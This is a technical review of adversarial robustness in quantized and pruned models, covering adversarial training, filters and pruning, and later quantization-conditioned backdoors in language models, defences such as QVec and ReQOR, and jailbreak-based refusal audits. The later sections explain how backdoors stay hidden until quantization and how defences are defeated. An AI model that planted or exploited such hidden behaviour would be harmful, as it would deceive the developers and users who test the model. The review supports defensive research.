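Rounding, hidden scores and query limits leave the decision boundary roughly where it was, so adversarial examples still exist for anyone who finds a way to search for them. In adversarial training, the developer moves the boundary by attacking the network during training and adjusting its weights until it classifies the altered images correctly. Only the values of the weights change, so the model's size, speed and energy use stay the same, but it classifies unaltered images less accurately.

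### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss L over the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within a limit ε. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write this as a min-max problem:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its label and δᵢ the noise added to it. The attacker chooses the noise to make the loss as large as possible, and the developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the training software approximates it, usually with PGD. For each batch of images, the software takes several PGD steps to find damaging noise, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the noisy images. Each update changes the network, so the old noise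 may no longer work and the software must search again for the next batch. If the search is weak, the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Costa and Pinto used ten steps per image, so each image took eleven passes instead of one. The extra computation is a serious burden for large models but hardly matters for one small enough to run on a microcontroller. ResNet-8 needs about 12.5 million multiplications to classify one CIFAR-10 image, and a training pass needs roughly three times as many. Fifty rounds through 50,000 images, at eleven passes each, come to about 10¹⁵ multiplications. A graphics card that sustained only a trillion per second would finish in about 17 minutes.

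The loss of clean accuracy is harder to avoid. Suppose that 1,000 pixel values average 0.005 above some midpoint in pictures of cats and 0.005 below it in pictures of dogs. One pixel is nearly useless for telling the two apart, but the sum of all 1,000 differences averages +5 for cats and −5 for dogs. An attacker who can change each value by 0.008 can lower the average cat's sum from +5 to −3. A robust network therefore has to ignore these pixels, even though they would help it classify unmodified pictures.

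Small networks are probably also harder to make robust, because robustness requires a more complex decision boundary. A robust network must give the same answer everywhere in a small box around each image, ε wide in every direction. A simple boundary may separate two images but still cut through the corners of their boxes, so the network needs a more complex one. It forms this boundary from its units, and ResNet-8, with about 78,000 parameters, has few spare units.

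### Six defences on microcontroller models

Costa and Pinto tried six defences on the three image models that they had attacked. Four of the defences change the training:

- Defensive distillation trains a student network on a teacher's softened output probabilities, which is meant to make it less sensitive to small changes in the input.
- PGD adversarial training is the method described above, here with ε = 0.008.
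- Ensemble adversarial training takes its adversarial examples from other networks, which avoids a fresh search at every step.
- Sinkhorn adversarial training uses PGD examples too, but with a loss that pulls the network's internal representations of the clean and altered images together.

The other two defences, Feature Squeezing and Pixel Defend, filter each image before it reaches the model. For the training defences, Costa and Pinto retrained the float-32 model and then quantized it, because the integer format used on microcontrollers gives no exact gradient to train with.

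The table gives the accuracy of the int8 models. Both attack columns use CIFAR-10 adversarial examples made on a float-32 model and then applied to the int8 version.

| Defence | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, Visual Wake Words | Clean, coffee | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner-L∞, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 91.0% | 97.0% | 9.8% | 5.6% |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 82.9% | 95.0% | 65.7% | 5.0% |
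| PGD adversarial training | 81.8% | 78.5% | 96.0% | 73.2% | 18.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6% | 74.8% | 97.4% | 8.2% | 4.0% |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3% | 77.9% | 95.1% | 72.3% | 19.0% |
| Feature Squeezing | 83.0% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| Pixel Defend | 84.9% | not tested | not tested | 55.2% | 58.6% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10, 12.5 on Visual Wake Words and 1.0 on the coffee data. The Visual Wake Words model, which detects people, went from about 9 mistakes per 100 ordinary pictures to more than 21. MLPerf Tiny requires 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Visual Wake Words, so the PGD-trained models would fail both thresholds.

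Network size can't explain all of this. The coffee and Visual Wake Words models are both DS-CNNs, yet one lost twelve times as many points as the other. The coffee task has only 1,747 images, and its classes may be easier to keep apart. Costa and Pinto did not train networks of several sizes on one task, which would test the capacity argument.

Defences need testing against more than one attack, as the results for defensive distillation show. The distilled model kept 65.7% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 5.0% under Carlini–Wagner, which needed no more distortion than on the undefended model. This is probably due to gradient masking, because distillation tends to push the raw class scores so far apart that the gradient vanishes, as it did in the binary networks that Gupta and Ajanthan examined.

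Ensemble adversarial training was a worse trade-off. It lowered the person detector's clean accuracy by 16 points, and AutoAttack still cut the int8 model's accuracy to 2.3%, compared with 2.2% without the defence. Costa and Pinto believe it would have done better with examples from stronger attacks.

### How robust the trained models are

PGD and Sinkhorn training moved the decision boundary further from the inputs. DeepFool, which estimates the distance to that boundary, needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.08 to change the predictions of the undefended float-32 CIFAR-10 model and 0.42 after PGD training. This average rose from 0.22 to 2.80 on Visual Wake Words and from 0.80 to 1.73 on the coffee data. Sinkhorn training moved the boundary slightly further than PGD training did.

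The adversarial accuracy of the int8 models is much less tidy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before and after PGD training | Visual Wake Words, before and after | Coffee, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, transferred | 9.8% → 73.2% | 2.2% → 81.4% | 9.5% → 76.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner-L∞, transferred | 5.6% → 18.0% | 3.3% → 42.6% | 3.3% → 29.5% |
| DeepFool, transferred | 78.4% → 43.4% | 69.9% → 43.6% | 40.6% → 25.9% |
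| Square-L∞, direct | 82.3% → 79.0% | 86.0% → 88.0% | 78.7% → 95.5% |
| Square-L2, direct | 67.8% → 54.0% | 64.6% → 83.5% | 65.2% → 67.0% |
| Boundary, direct | 6.5% → 79.5% | – | 1.0% → 1.5% |
| GeoDA, direct | 13.0% → 13.0% | – | 4.5% → 2.0% |

PGD training appears to make the models weaker against DeepFool because DeepFool has no fixed budget. It keeps adding noise until the float-32 model fails, so a more robust model receives more noise. As Costa and Pinto point out, the changes made against the PGD-trained models were large enough to survive int8 rounding, which erased many of the smaller changes made against the undefended models.

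The same difference in perturbation budgets probably explains much of their conclusion that no training defence stops adversarial examples from transferring to int8. The model had trained against changes of up to 0.008 per pixel value on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack's examples were limited to half that, 0.004, and mostly failed. Carlini–Wagner's examples, whose largest changes averaged about 0.02, more than twice the training limit, mostly worked. There is no reason to expect a network trained to resist changes of 0.008 to resist changes of 0.02 on any hardware.

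The 73.2% is for a change of 0.004, about an eighth of the usual research limit of 8/255, which Huckelberry and colleagues used in their surrogate attack. These results therefore give little idea of how well the PGD-trained model would resist noise that strong. A developer who needs to resist stronger noise would have to train with a larger ε, and would probably lose more clean accuracy.

Several other entries are doubtful. The person detector classified 78.5% of clean images correctly but 88.0% of images under the Square-L∞ attack, which is impossible if the images were the same. The direct-attack figures for the PGD-trained models are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests samples of only 200 images, and this sample seems to have been easier than the full test set. The Square-L2 attack had a distortion limit of 1 on CIFAR-10, yet the average distortion on the int8 model was 2.23. The Boundary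 Attack's failure on the int8 CIFAR-10 model is hard to believe, since it cut the float-32 version's accuracy to 18.5% and GeoDA cut the int8 version's to 13.0%.

Robustness gained in float-32 seems to survive conversion to int8. Under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model kept 69.3% accuracy in float-32, 70.7% in int16 and 73.2% in int8. This may not hold at lower precision. Costa and Pinto cite work by Song and colleagues in which adversarially trained networks with weights below five bits were more vulnerable than their full-precision counterparts.

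The value of adversarial training depends on how often the model is attacked. On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowers accuracy by 5.7 points on clean images and raises it by 63.4 under AutoAttack, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 8% of images are adversarial. On the coffee data the break-even point is about 1.5%. Most cameras will never be attacked that often. But a lock that opens for an intruder does more harm than one that occasionally rejects its owner, so overall accuracy understates the value of the defence.

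### Filters in front of the model

Feature Squeezing combines two operations. The first reduces the number of shades. With 4 bits per colour there are 16 levels, 0.067 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and the filter rounds each pixel value to the nearest level. Noise of 0.004 usually disappears. For example, 0.520 and 0.524 both become 0.533. But about 6% of the time the noise moves a value across a rounding boundary and grows to 0.067, as when 0.498 becomes 0.467 and 0.502 becomes 0.533. The second operation smooths the picture by replacing each value with a typical one from its neighbourhood, such as the median.

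Reducing the shades takes one bit shift per value. Smoothing takes more computation, and how much depends on the size of the neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, Costa and Pinto used a window of 2 × 2 pixels, which requires reading about 12,000 values per image, little work compared with the network's 12.5 million multiplications. For Visual Wake Words they used 6 × 6, which requires reading about a million values and sorting them in groups of 36. They judge the filter practical on microcontrollers with signal-processing instructions or a floating-point unit, which the smallest Arm cores lack. They call the overhead "probably insignificant" but give no measurement. In its original form, Feature Squeezing also compares the model's outputs for the filtered and unfiltered images and raises an alarm if they differ too much. That requires two inferences, so it would roughly double the time and energy per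 image.

Pixel Defend uses a second neural network to redraw each image so that it resembles the training data. The version in these tests had more than two million parameters, about 26 times as many as the ResNet-8 classifier it was protecting. It doesn't fit on a microcontroller, and the much simpler Feature Squeezing did better in most of the tests.

On the coffee data, Feature Squeezing mostly failed against the strongest attacks, with 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.2% under Carlini–Wagner. The filter and attack settings explain this better than image size does. The coffee filter kept all 8 bits of colour and used only a 2 × 2 window, whereas the CIFAR-10 filter cut the colours to 4 bits and the Visual Wake Words filter smoothed over 6 × 6. AutoAttack was also allowed changes more than twice as large on the coffee images. Costa and Pinto blame the larger images, in which the attacks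 altered more pixels, but these attacks altered nearly every pixel value on the other datasets as well.

On Visual Wake Words, clean int8 accuracy rose from 91.0% to 96.6% with the filter. A filter that only blurs the picture shouldn't improve a person detector that much, so the filtered and unfiltered figures probably come from different test images.

Good results were also easier to achieve for the filters than for adversarial training, because Costa and Pinto ran new attacks on each retrained model but tested the filters only on adversarial examples made for undefended models. They reasoned that filters mask gradients, so a new attack might fail and give a false sense of security. That is a good argument against relying on gradient attacks alone, but the Boundary Attack and GeoDA don't need gradients and could have been run with the filter in place.

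A real attacker would adapt to the filter. An attacker with the weights can ignore the filter's rounding when computing the gradient, much as the straight-through estimator does in a quantized network. If attackers have only the device, they can train a surrogate on its outputs, which already include the effect of the filter. Until someone runs such attacks, Feature Squeezing's 71.4% against Carlini–Wagner can't be fairly compared with PGD training's 18.0%. Costa and Pinto suggest using both defences together on chips that can run the filter, but they did not test the combination.

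### Pruning with robustness in mind

A developer who prunes a robust network has to decide which weights it can lose. Piras and colleagues describe pruning as the search for a mask m, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and deletes the rest. Adding an attacker to the search gives

min_m Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

where θ ⊙ m multiplies each weight by its one or zero, and the mask may contain only as many ones as the device has room for. Pruning 90% of a 78,000-weight network leaves 7,800, and the number of ways to choose them is far too large to search.

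The simple approach is to train the network adversarially, delete the weights closest to zero and train adversarially again. But size is a crude guide to which weights to keep, because a large weight may respond to fine texture that an attacker can easily change, while a small one may help to detect an outline. Two methods, HYDRA and HARP, give each weight a score, tune the scores to reduce the loss on adversarial examples, delete the weights with the lowest scores and retrain. HYDRA prunes each layer separately. HARP ranks weights across the whole network, so it can remove fewer weights from fragile layers and more from redundant ones. It can also delete whole channels.

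Piras and colleagues found 26 methods for robust pruning in a survey of more than 50 papers. Fifteen prune after training, six before it and five during it. Some methods prune and retrain repeatedly, for example in three rounds that each remove 30% of the original weights, but this had negligible benefit over doing it once in published comparisons.

By their classification, half of the 26 methods can only delete scattered weights, so a developer who needs speed can choose from the other 13. That choice has been difficult because the methods' inventors tested them with different attacks and settings. Piras and colleagues therefore built a common benchmark that uses AutoAttack and an improved version of FMN, a minimum-distance attack. FMN finds the smallest noise that fools the model on each image, so a single run shows how accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed more noise.

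Earlier studies disagree about whether pruning helps or harms robustness. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) describes one that found heavy pruning of small weights harmful and two that found pruned or sparse networks more robust. Dangarikar and Merkel ran their own test on MNIST digits using a network with three convolutional layers. They trained it with PGD examples at ε = 0.3, deleted the smallest weights across the whole network and retrained the remaining weights. The table shows averages over five runs, with attacks also at ε = 0.3.

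| Weights deleted | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 98.4% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| 60% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| 80% | 98.3% | 92.2% | 89.6% |

Accuracy under attack varied by about one point between runs, so there is no visible effect up to 60% and perhaps a slight loss at 80%. The same networks were less tolerant of damaged weights than normally trained ones, which is a separate drawback of adversarial training.

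This is encouraging but weak evidence for embedded models. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so a network can remove a lot of noise with a simple threshold. The network also had more parameters than it needed. Dangarikar and Merkel don't mention any layers that shrink the image, and if there were none, about 90% of the network's 557,000 parameters would be in the final layer. Pruning could remove most of these and leave the convolutions almost unchanged, but ResNet-8 has no similar surplus to remove.

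### Adding robustness late

A developer with a working model may prefer to fine-tune it on adversarial examples instead of retraining it from scratch. Dangarikar and Merkel trained their unpruned network normally for ten rounds, then for five more on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss. With 40 PGD steps per image, an adversarial round takes about 42 passes per image, so their schedule took about 220 passes per image, compared with 630 if all fifteen rounds had been adversarial. The network reached 91.2% accuracy under PGD, but they didn't train one adversarially from the start, so the experiment can't show how much robustness is lost by fine-tuning instead.

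According to Piras and colleagues, nearly all methods that prune after training use adversarial examples both before and after pruning. One exception, PwoA, trains only the original network on adversarial examples and then distils it into the pruned one.

Fine-tuning a model as small as ResNet-8 saves only two thirds of a few minutes' computing, which is a weak reason to choose it. It makes more sense when the original training took a long time or used data that the developer no longer has in full. The developer must still start from the float-32 weights, or convert the int8 file back to floating point, and then quantize the fine-tuned model again and recheck its accuracy.

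### Controlling how far noise can grow

Adversarial training works by example. Another approach limits how strongly the network can react to any change at all. The measure is the Lipschitz constant K, the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. If K is 3, a small change to the input can change the output by at most three times as much. Layers compound. If each of eight layers can stretch a change by 1.5, the whole network could stretch it nearly 26 times.

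*Defensive Quantization* (Lin et al., 2019) applies this idea to quantized networks. According to Costa and Pinto, the method simulates rounding during training while keeping the network's Lipschitz constant below 1. This prevents noise from growing from layer to layer, so less of it becomes large enough for rounding to turn it into a full step. Lin and colleagues also combined the method with adversarial training and Feature Squeezing. Defensive Quantization adds no work on the device, but it also weakens the network's response to small genuine differences, which limits how well the network can separate similar classes.

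Compression may push in the opposite direction. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, look at the operator norm of each layer, the largest factor by which its weight matrix W can stretch a change. A matrix is easy to compress if a few of its rows, or a few of the independent directions in which it stretches its input, carry most of the weight. For directions, they prove that

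‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε) / (1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

Here ‖W‖₂ is the operator norm, h is the width of the layer and k is the number of dominant directions. The share of the total stretching left to all the other directions is ε, and β describes how uneven the dominant ones are. The overall size of the weights, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The limit rises as k gets smaller, so a more compressible layer can be more sensitive. A similar formula covers the case where a few rows dominate.

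Suppose a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs stretches all 64 directions by a factor of 1, which gives its weights an overall size of 8. If training concentrates the same overall size into four equal directions, each stretches by a factor of 4. An attacker who finds one of these directions gets four times the effect from the same noise. The formula gives an upper limit of 16 here, which overstates the danger. An upper limit alone can't show that sensitivity rises, but Barsbey and colleagues also supply lower limits.

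Two layers that can each amplify a change in their input by a factor of 4 could together amplify it by a factor of 16, but only if the first layer's strongest output direction lines up with the direction to which the second layer is most sensitive. Perfect alignment is unlikely, so Barsbey and colleagues add a correction for how well consecutive layers line up.

In their experiments on synthetic and realistic tasks, more compressible networks were easier to attack. In one example, noise too weak to move an image across an ordinary network's decision boundary was enough to do so in a low-rank network, whose weight matrices have few dominant directions. The weakness persisted after adversarial training and when the researchers reused a network for a new task. It also contributed to universal adversarial examples, in which one pattern of noise fools the model on many images. An attacker with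 a camera could prepare such noise once and reuse it.

The Lipschitz constant is an imperfect guide to robustness, however. In a network without bias terms, like those in this proof, halving all the weights in a layer halves the constant but leaves every classification unchanged, because the gap between the winning class and the runner-up also halves. Robustness depends on that gap relative to the network's sensitivity. Limiting the overall size of the weights therefore achieves little on its own, and a useful method would have to spread the stretching over more directions.

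The theory is consistent with the MNIST results because the two concern different kinds of compression. Dangarikar and Merkel deleted scattered weights, which doesn't necessarily concentrate a layer into a few rows or directions. The theory covers compression by whole channels or low-rank matrices, the kind that also speeds up a network on ordinary hardware. Deleting a channel that is already zero changes neither the network's output nor its sensitivity. Any harm comes earlier, from whatever made the channel dispensable, so a developer should measure robustness both before and after pruning.

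## Behaviour that appears or disappears when a model is compressed

Most developers test a network in float-32 and ship a quantized copy. The copy usually has about the same clean accuracy, but it can differ in ways those tests don't measure. It may react to a hidden trigger that had no effect on the original, or answer a harmful request that the original refused. Such differences can result from an attack or from ordinary rounding.

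### Room for a hidden change

Quantization maps every weight within a known interval to the same stored value. With a scale of 0.01, any weight between 0.365 and 0.375 becomes 0.37, so weights of 0.374 and 0.376 are stored a full step apart in the int8 file.

Anyone who knows the int8 format can predict which way each weight will round. A huge number of float-32 models convert to the same int8 file, and they don't all behave alike. Someone who controls the training can therefore look for a float-32 model that behaves well but whose int8 version does not.

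Like adversarial noise, tiny changes to the weights add up if they all push the output in the same direction. Suppose a filter adds 576 products and every input is 1. Ordinary rounding errors of up to 0.005 per weight would typically move the sum by about 0.07, but if every error were 0.005 in the same direction, the sum would move by 2.88.

### From image classifiers to language models

A quantization-conditioned backdoor stays inactive until someone quantizes the model. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) trace the idea to Qu-ANTI-zation, a 2021 attack by Hong and colleagues that used rounding to make image classifiers choose a particular wrong class. Ma and colleagues later made such attacks more stable and more likely to survive a change of quantization scheme. Tian and colleagues built backdoors that pruning activates.

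Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to language models in 2024. Once quantized, their models inserted a chosen phrase into replies, refused harmless requests or wrote insecure code. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Gemma-2B, a small language model, used the attacker's keyword in 0.07% of replies at full precision and 92.9% in 8-bit form. For StarCoder-1B, a code-writing model, the share of secure answers fell from 49% to 2.7%.

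Later attacks cover more formats and behaviours. In 2025, Egashira and colleagues attacked GGUF, a common file format for running language models on phones and laptops. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes Q-Misalign, another 2025 attack, whose quantized models answer harmful requests even after further training.

The image attacks still need a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture, so measuring the shipped int8 classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images won't reveal the backdoor. The language-model attacks need no trigger, so a developer can expose them by testing the quantized file with ordinary prompts.

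### Subtracting the rounding error

Yang and colleagues' defence, QVec, borrows from task arithmetic. Subtracting one version of a model's weights from another gives a list of changes, and adding or subtracting that list can add or remove a behaviour. QVec treats the change made by quantization as the malicious one. If W stands for the original weights and Q(W) for the quantized ones, the change is

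δ = Q(W) − W

The developer moves the original weights a little in the opposite direction,

W′ = W − αδ

and then quantizes W′. For the weight 0.374, δ is −0.004. With α = 0.3, the corrected weight is 0.3752, which now rounds to 0.38 instead of 0.37. A weight of 0.371 moves only to 0.3713 and still rounds to 0.37. QVec therefore flips the weights that were already close to a rounding boundary. If rounding errors are evenly spread and the scale stays the same, α = 0.3 flips about 23% of them.

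The direction of the correction matters. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the values of δ within each layer, they needed an α of about 0.8 to get the best result, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the real δ.

To choose α, the developer tries several values and keeps those that preserve a set share of clean accuracy, here 98%, both before and after quantization. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, QVec cut the share of triggered images classified as the attacker's class from about 97–98% to below 2%, at both 8 and 4 bits. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. The results were weaker on MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. The table compares QVec with EFRAP, an earlier defence that also changes how individual weights are rounded. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

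| Attack on MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | No defence | EFRAP | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira method, 8-bit | 93.6% / 97.3% | 92.3% / 0.5% | 91.1% / 0.2% |
| Qu-ANTI-zation, 8-bit | 86.4% / 96.7% | 88.3% / 1.3% | 90.3% / 5.2% |
| Egashira method, 4-bit | 92.9% / 97.3% | 88.8% / 5.4% | 90.9% / 18.2% |
| Qu-ANTI-zation, 4-bit | 67.9% / 97.9% | 85.1% / 1.5% | 82.2% / 14.3% |

At 4 bits, EFRAP left far fewer working triggers. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, no α met the 98% limit for one 4-bit ResNet-18, so QVec fell back to α = 0, which left the model undefended. Relaxing the limit to 95% cut attack success from 96.6% to 10.0%.

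These figures are probably best cases. QVec's procedure picks the value of α with the lowest attack success among those that preserve accuracy, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success. Seo and colleagues instead fixed α at 0.3 and tested four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Average attack success stayed below 7% for every combination of model, attack and behaviour, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 4.9 to 11.4 points.

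QVec adds nothing to the device's memory use or latency, because the correction happens before the model ships. It requires the full-precision weights, so it can't help someone who downloads a file that is already quantized. It also assumes that the quantization tool hasn't been compromised, and two attacks from 2026, QURA and LLMQuA, tamper with that tool.

### An attack that survives the correction

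Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could defeat QVec by planting extreme weights, which stretch the quantization scale. The attack largely failed on an 8-bit CIFAR-10 model. Clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 61.2%, and QVec still cut attack success from 91.9% to 8.0%.

Zhan and colleagues found a more effective version for language models, in which the outliers make other weights round to zero. In Seo and colleagues' tests, this attack succeeded 68.2% of the time without a defence and 65.6% with QVec. QVec may have made little difference because a weight w that rounds to zero has δ = −w, so the formula with α = 0.3 changes it to 1.3w. That still rounds to zero if the scale is large enough. A simpler defence, adding random noise to the weights before quantization, reduced attack success to 58.7%.

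ReQOR, the repair that Seo and colleagues propose, corrects each layer's output instead of its weights. The developer runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and feeds the same inputs to the full-precision version of each layer. The two outputs tend to differ mainly in a few directions, and a pair of small matrices added to each layer restores the full-precision output in those directions.

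With 32 directions per layer, ReQOR cut the outlier attack's success rate to 6.9%. It increased the average model size from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB (about 3.2%), and the device has to do the extra multiplications for every token (a word or piece of a word). Restoring every direction found in the tests cut the success rate to 0.3% but took 4.90 GiB, which defeats much of the purpose of quantizing. An attacker who knows about ReQOR might be able to hide the differences on harmless prompts, but Seo and colleagues did not test this.

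### Scanning a quantized model

Backdoor detectors look for signs that a model has been tampered with. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five of them:

- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that sends every image to a given class, and flags a class whose patch is unusually small.
- Activation Clustering looks for a separate group among the network's internal responses to one class.
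- Spectral Signatures looks for outliers in the direction where those responses vary most.
- STRIP blends an image with others and checks whether the model stays suspiciously certain.
- Fine-Pruning looks for units that stay inactive on clean images.

The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Adding a white square of 3 × 3 pixels to any image made the networks assign it to the attacker's chosen class. This was an ordinary backdoor, active at every precision, and only Neural Cleanse ever detected it.

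| Dataset | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | float-32 | 90.8% | 99.8% | found it |
| CIFAR-10 | int8 | 90.8% | 99.8% | missed it |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | missed it |
| GTSRB | float-32 | 96.0% | 99.4% | found it |
| GTSRB | int8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | missed it |
| GTSRB | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | found it |

Pandey and Ye report that detection fell from 20% (two of ten tests) in float-32 to 0% in int8. Both detections came from the same detector. The other four detectors had already failed in float-32, so their results provide no evidence about the effect of quantization.

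The int8 failure also looks like a software problem. Neural Cleanse needs a gradient to search for its patches, and on the int8 CIFAR-10 model it returned patches of the same size, 27.9, for every class. On the float-32 model the sizes varied, with 215.6 for the attacker's class and a median of 282.1. Pandey and Ye attribute this to flat regions created by rounding, but ten identical results suggest that the search received no useful gradient. They used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default leaves convolutions in float-32. In ResNet-18, it would have quantized only the final layer, so the test is weak evidence about a fully int8 network.

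The 4-bit test rounded the weights but kept the arithmetic in floating point, so gradients could still be computed. Neural Cleanse then found the backdoor on GTSRB but missed the one on CIFAR-10, where rounding had badly damaged the whole model.

Pandey and Ye advise developers to run detectors before quantization. This makes sense for ordinary backdoors, but a quantization-conditioned backdoor is still inactive then. A developer could convert the shipped int8 weights back to floating point and scan that copy too, which would restore the gradient while keeping the rounding that activates the backdoor. Pandey and Ye did not try this on a quantization-conditioned backdoor. Four of five detectors also missed a backdoor triggered by a plain white square, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a model is safe.

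### Refusals that change by accident

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Models small enough for phones and edge boards usually ship at about 4 bits per weight, and rounding the weights can change what the models refuse even if nobody has tampered with them.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized builds of six models of up to about 7 billion parameters with higher-precision versions. The builds included GGUF files, whose names start with a nominal bit width, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the rounded values. The table counts builds whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while answer quality stayed about the same or improved. The last column gives the largest change in either direction, according to an AI judge.

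| Format | Builds | Refusals fell, quality held | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The worst case was a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 68 points. Its score for answer quality rose by 8.5 points, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved it. The count depends partly on the method used to recognise refusals. The Q3_K_S build is in the third column because its refusal rate fell by 13.6 points, but the judge found no change above 8.2 points in that format.

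Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller changes in both directions in a study of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. As rated by an AI judge, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33.

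In the other test, models received jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of them, down from 45.0%. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Shuffled rounding errors and random noise shifted the models in both directions, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the real errors seemed to reverse the shifts, although neither reversal was significant on its own. Halving the errors in Llama still made it 5.8 points less compliant, while the probability it gave to ordinary text hardly changed. Accidental shifts therefore depend on the pattern of rounding,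 much as deliberate backdoors do.

This may explain why even audits of the same model produce different results. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 21 to 23 points less often. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the AWQ build showed no significant change and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. The two audits used different prompts and probably different builds, since Kaya didn't use the usual software package to make them.

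Other studies also give mixed results. Kaya reports that Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized variants and found that no method was consistently safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen or weaken refusals.

Bit width only roughly predicts whether compression will change a model's behaviour. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds changed significantly after correction for multiple tests, and Kadadekar found little change at 5 bits and above. Results at 4 bits depend on the format. Q4_K_M changed refusals by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's audit and had no significant effect in Kaya's. Q4_K_M files actually use 5.0 bits per weight, but another format that uses the same number of bits made Qwen2.5-3B 4.1 points more likely to continue a harmful answer.

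These measurements only cover quantization. Pruning can change a weight by much more than half a rounding step, so a pruned chat model needs its own refusal tests.

### Repairing the safety training

Several methods try to preserve or restore refusals. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches the safety training of quantized models. It also considers the sample text used during quantization, which can itself do damage, at three levels of increasing risk: ordinary task data, ten examples that urge the model to obey, and harmful requests paired with harmful answers. *Q-realign* (2026) builds the repair into the quantization step. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) protects the most important weights and checks safety in Korean and Arabic as well as English. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) works earlier, using a training method meant to help refusals survive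 later changes to the weights.

Kadadekar's audit didn't include repairs of this kind. Every repair produces new weights with their own rounding errors, so the developer has to test the repaired file too.

### Testing the file that ships

Developers should test the exact file that users will receive, in the software that will run it, and compare its behaviour with the original model's. A digital signature can then show that a device received the tested file, but it is not evidence of how an untested file behaves.

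A microcontroller that classifies 30 images a second can work through 10,000 test images in under six minutes. Chat models take longer. Kaya's main prompt sets contain 562 harmful requests, 400 jailbreaks and 460 harmless requests. With replies limited to 128 tokens, one build may generate about 182,000 tokens, which would take five hours on an edge board producing ten tokens a second. Testing the original model and six compressed versions would take about 35 hours, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after every update. A server can do the same work much faster, but its software may not reproduce the device's arithmetic exactly.

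Testing with fewer prompts saves time but can miss real changes. Even at 8 bits, the judged result changed on 3–10% of Kaya's forced-start prompts, although these changes roughly cancelled out. At 4 bits, it changed on up to about 18%. With that much variation, a shift can be measured to within about 3.5 points using 562 prompts, but only to within about 8 using 100. The judged shift in Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points, so the smaller test would probably have missed it.

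Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand to check the AI judge and found that it missed many harmful answers, often because the length limit had cut them off. Testing many builds also produces false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed.

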